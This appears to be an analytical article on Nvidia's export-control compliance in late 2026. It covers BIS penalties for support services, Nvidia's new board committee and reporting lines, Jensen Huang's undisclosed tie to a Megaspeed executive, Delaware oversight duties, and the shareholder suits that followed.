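The way BIS calculates fines gives it less reason to pursue violations that involve support. Twice the value of a free service is zero, so only the fixed sum of about $374,000 per violation applies. BIS could count each session as a separate violation, but 20 sessions would still come to only about $7.5 million, even if they made a listed laboratory's cluster 50% more productive. This should be little comfort to vendors, because criminal penalties and the loss of export privileges do not depend on price.

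### Nvidia's new controls

Before November 2026 it was unclear who ran export compliance at Nvidia. Huang reportedly told House members that Tim Teter, the general counsel, was "really in charge". A day later, Teter testified that Nvidia had "no real person in charge" of compliance, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Engadget's *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony* also reports that, according to Meeks, Teter knew of no checks on H200s after they reached China, although employees had raised concerns about diversion, including through an internal hotline.

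These sessions were closed, so the public has only the lawmakers' descriptions of them, and Teter may not have known of every inspection. If the lawmakers' account is right, Nvidia had a channel for reports but nobody clearly responsible for acting on them.

On 17 November Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export control, with three directors and Suzanne Nora Johnson as chair. The national security and trade compliance teams report directly to the committee as well as to the chief executive, so they can go around an executive who wants to ignore a problem. The committee must meet at least quarterly and will hire outside experts. Quarterly meetings are enough for reviewing the programme but far too slow for resolving a disputed hold, so the committee needs a member whom the compliance chief can reach the same day.

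Nvidia changed its new compliance chief's reporting line within a week. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026) reports that on 23 November, when Huang returned, Nvidia said the compliance chief would report to the board's Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that on 30 November the company said the compliance chief would report to the chief executive and the board, and that it was considering outside candidates. Huang needs regular reports from the compliance chief, but he should not decide that person's pay or dismissal, especially while the board is still investigating him.

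Nvidia's new vice president for global intelligence and national security will lead people with government experience, who will assess the risks of its "products, services and customers". The word "services" is the clearest sign that the new controls might cover engineering support. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes Nvidia's plan to integrate compliance with its customer, partner, sales, operations and finance teams, a list that omits engineering. Nvidia counts its solution architects as sales staff, so the plan may cover them, but it might not cover an engineer who writes libraries and helps a laboratory informally.

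### The conflict of interest that Huang did not disclose

Jensen Huang had a personal relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), then an executive at Megaspeed. He told the Senate he had not reported it to Nvidia's board or to the government, according to The Korea Times. The allegation that she worked for Chinese intelligence is unproven. Attorney General Todd Blanche said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, as Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) reports. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information.

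The conflict of interest existed whether or not the allegation is true. Nvidia was deciding how much to sell to Megaspeed, whether to inspect its sites and what to say publicly about the company, while Nvidia's chief executive had a personal reason to favour one of Megaspeed's executives. Because Huang did not disclose the relationship, nobody could keep him out of those decisions.

Teter did act without Huang, who testified that he learnt of Megaspeed's no-sell listing only "sometime later". If that is correct, Nvidia could stop sales to a large customer without its chief executive's approval, which is how a hold should work. But Huang kept speaking for Nvidia about Megaspeed, including in his Bloomberg interview five months after the listing.

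Lawmakers say Teter's evidence contradicted Jensen Huang's, though they have given few specifics. Meeks said Teter told them that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job in government relations, which he had not mentioned the day before. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Nvidia declined to comment. Teter also reportedly said he contacted the Commerce Department because Jensen Huang had spoken to Megaspeed's lawyer after the Singapore authorities questioned Alice Huang. A chief executive who had declared a conflict of interest would have left that conversation to the lawyers.

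Vendors already ask executives about shares they hold in customers, and could ask about close personal ties on the same yearly form. An executive would only have to disclose a close personal tie to a senior person at a particular customer, without describing the relationship. The board committee could then keep the executive out of decisions on supply, inspections and holds, and out of public statements about the customer. Some executives would still lie or leave the form blank, but the company could discipline them for that without having to judge their private lives.

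### What directors owe, and what shareholders claim

Nvidia is incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a *duty of oversight*. Under the *Caremark* decision (1996) and later cases, directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Carelessness alone is not a breach, so most of these claims fail. One exception was *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), where the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice cream company after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety. In 2023 a Delaware judge held that executives owe a similar duty within their own areas. That duty would apply to a chief compliance officer who fails to pass a warning to the board.

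Export control is about as central to Nvidia as food safety is to an ice cream maker. Nvidia's code of conduct refers to a compliance committee, so shareholders would struggle to show that the company had no compliance system at all. They would have a better chance of showing that the board ignored warnings. In a June 2026 letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Warren listed public reports and indictments about diverted chips and wrote that it was unclear whether they had prompted scrutiny by the board. Shareholders would still have to prove that the directors themselves knew of serious warnings and chose to do nothing.

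On 11 November Flor Angela Vanegas made such a claim against 16 Nvidia directors and executives in a *derivative* suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf and in which any damages go to the company. Corso (2026), in *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*, reports that the defendants allegedly ignored warning signs about Huang's relationship and made $2 billion from insider trades. Most of that sum came from one director, Mark Stevens, who allegedly sold nearly $1.5 billion of stock, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Board Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged Insider Trading and Spy Scandal*. Large sales are insider trading only if the sellers knew something important that the public did not. Vanegas must also normally show that at least half the board could not judge the claims impartially, because otherwise the directors decide whether the company sues.

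The other suit is a class action for investors' own losses. Mark Kistenmacher sued Nvidia and Huang on 9 November on behalf of people who bought Nvidia securities between 9 October 2025 and 8 November 2026. He alleges that Nvidia and Huang misled investors by calling Huang's dealings with Megaspeed normal and by saying that a review had found no diversion. The claims are unproven, as IBTimes UK's *Nvidia and Jensen Huang Sued by Shareholders Over Disclosures* (2026) stresses.

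Huang's testimony on 3 December may have given Kistenmacher a better argument than the one he filed. An investor could reasonably call Nvidia's statements misleading because they left out the blocked inspections and the no-sell listing, whatever Huang's personal relationships were. But investors can recover only losses that the misleading statements caused, and the price fall in the complaint followed news of the relationship.

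The later recovery in Nvidia's shares could also shrink the claim. They closed at $178.67 on 9 November, down 4.27% from about $186.64. Under federal securities law, an investor who keeps the shares can generally recover no more than the purchase price minus the average closing price over the 90 days after the truth emerges, a period that runs here until early February 2027. If that average were $183, someone who had bought at $186.64 could recover at most $3.64 a share, and nothing if it were above $186.64. According to The Vanguard USA, the shares rose by more than 30% before the market opened on the day Huang returned.
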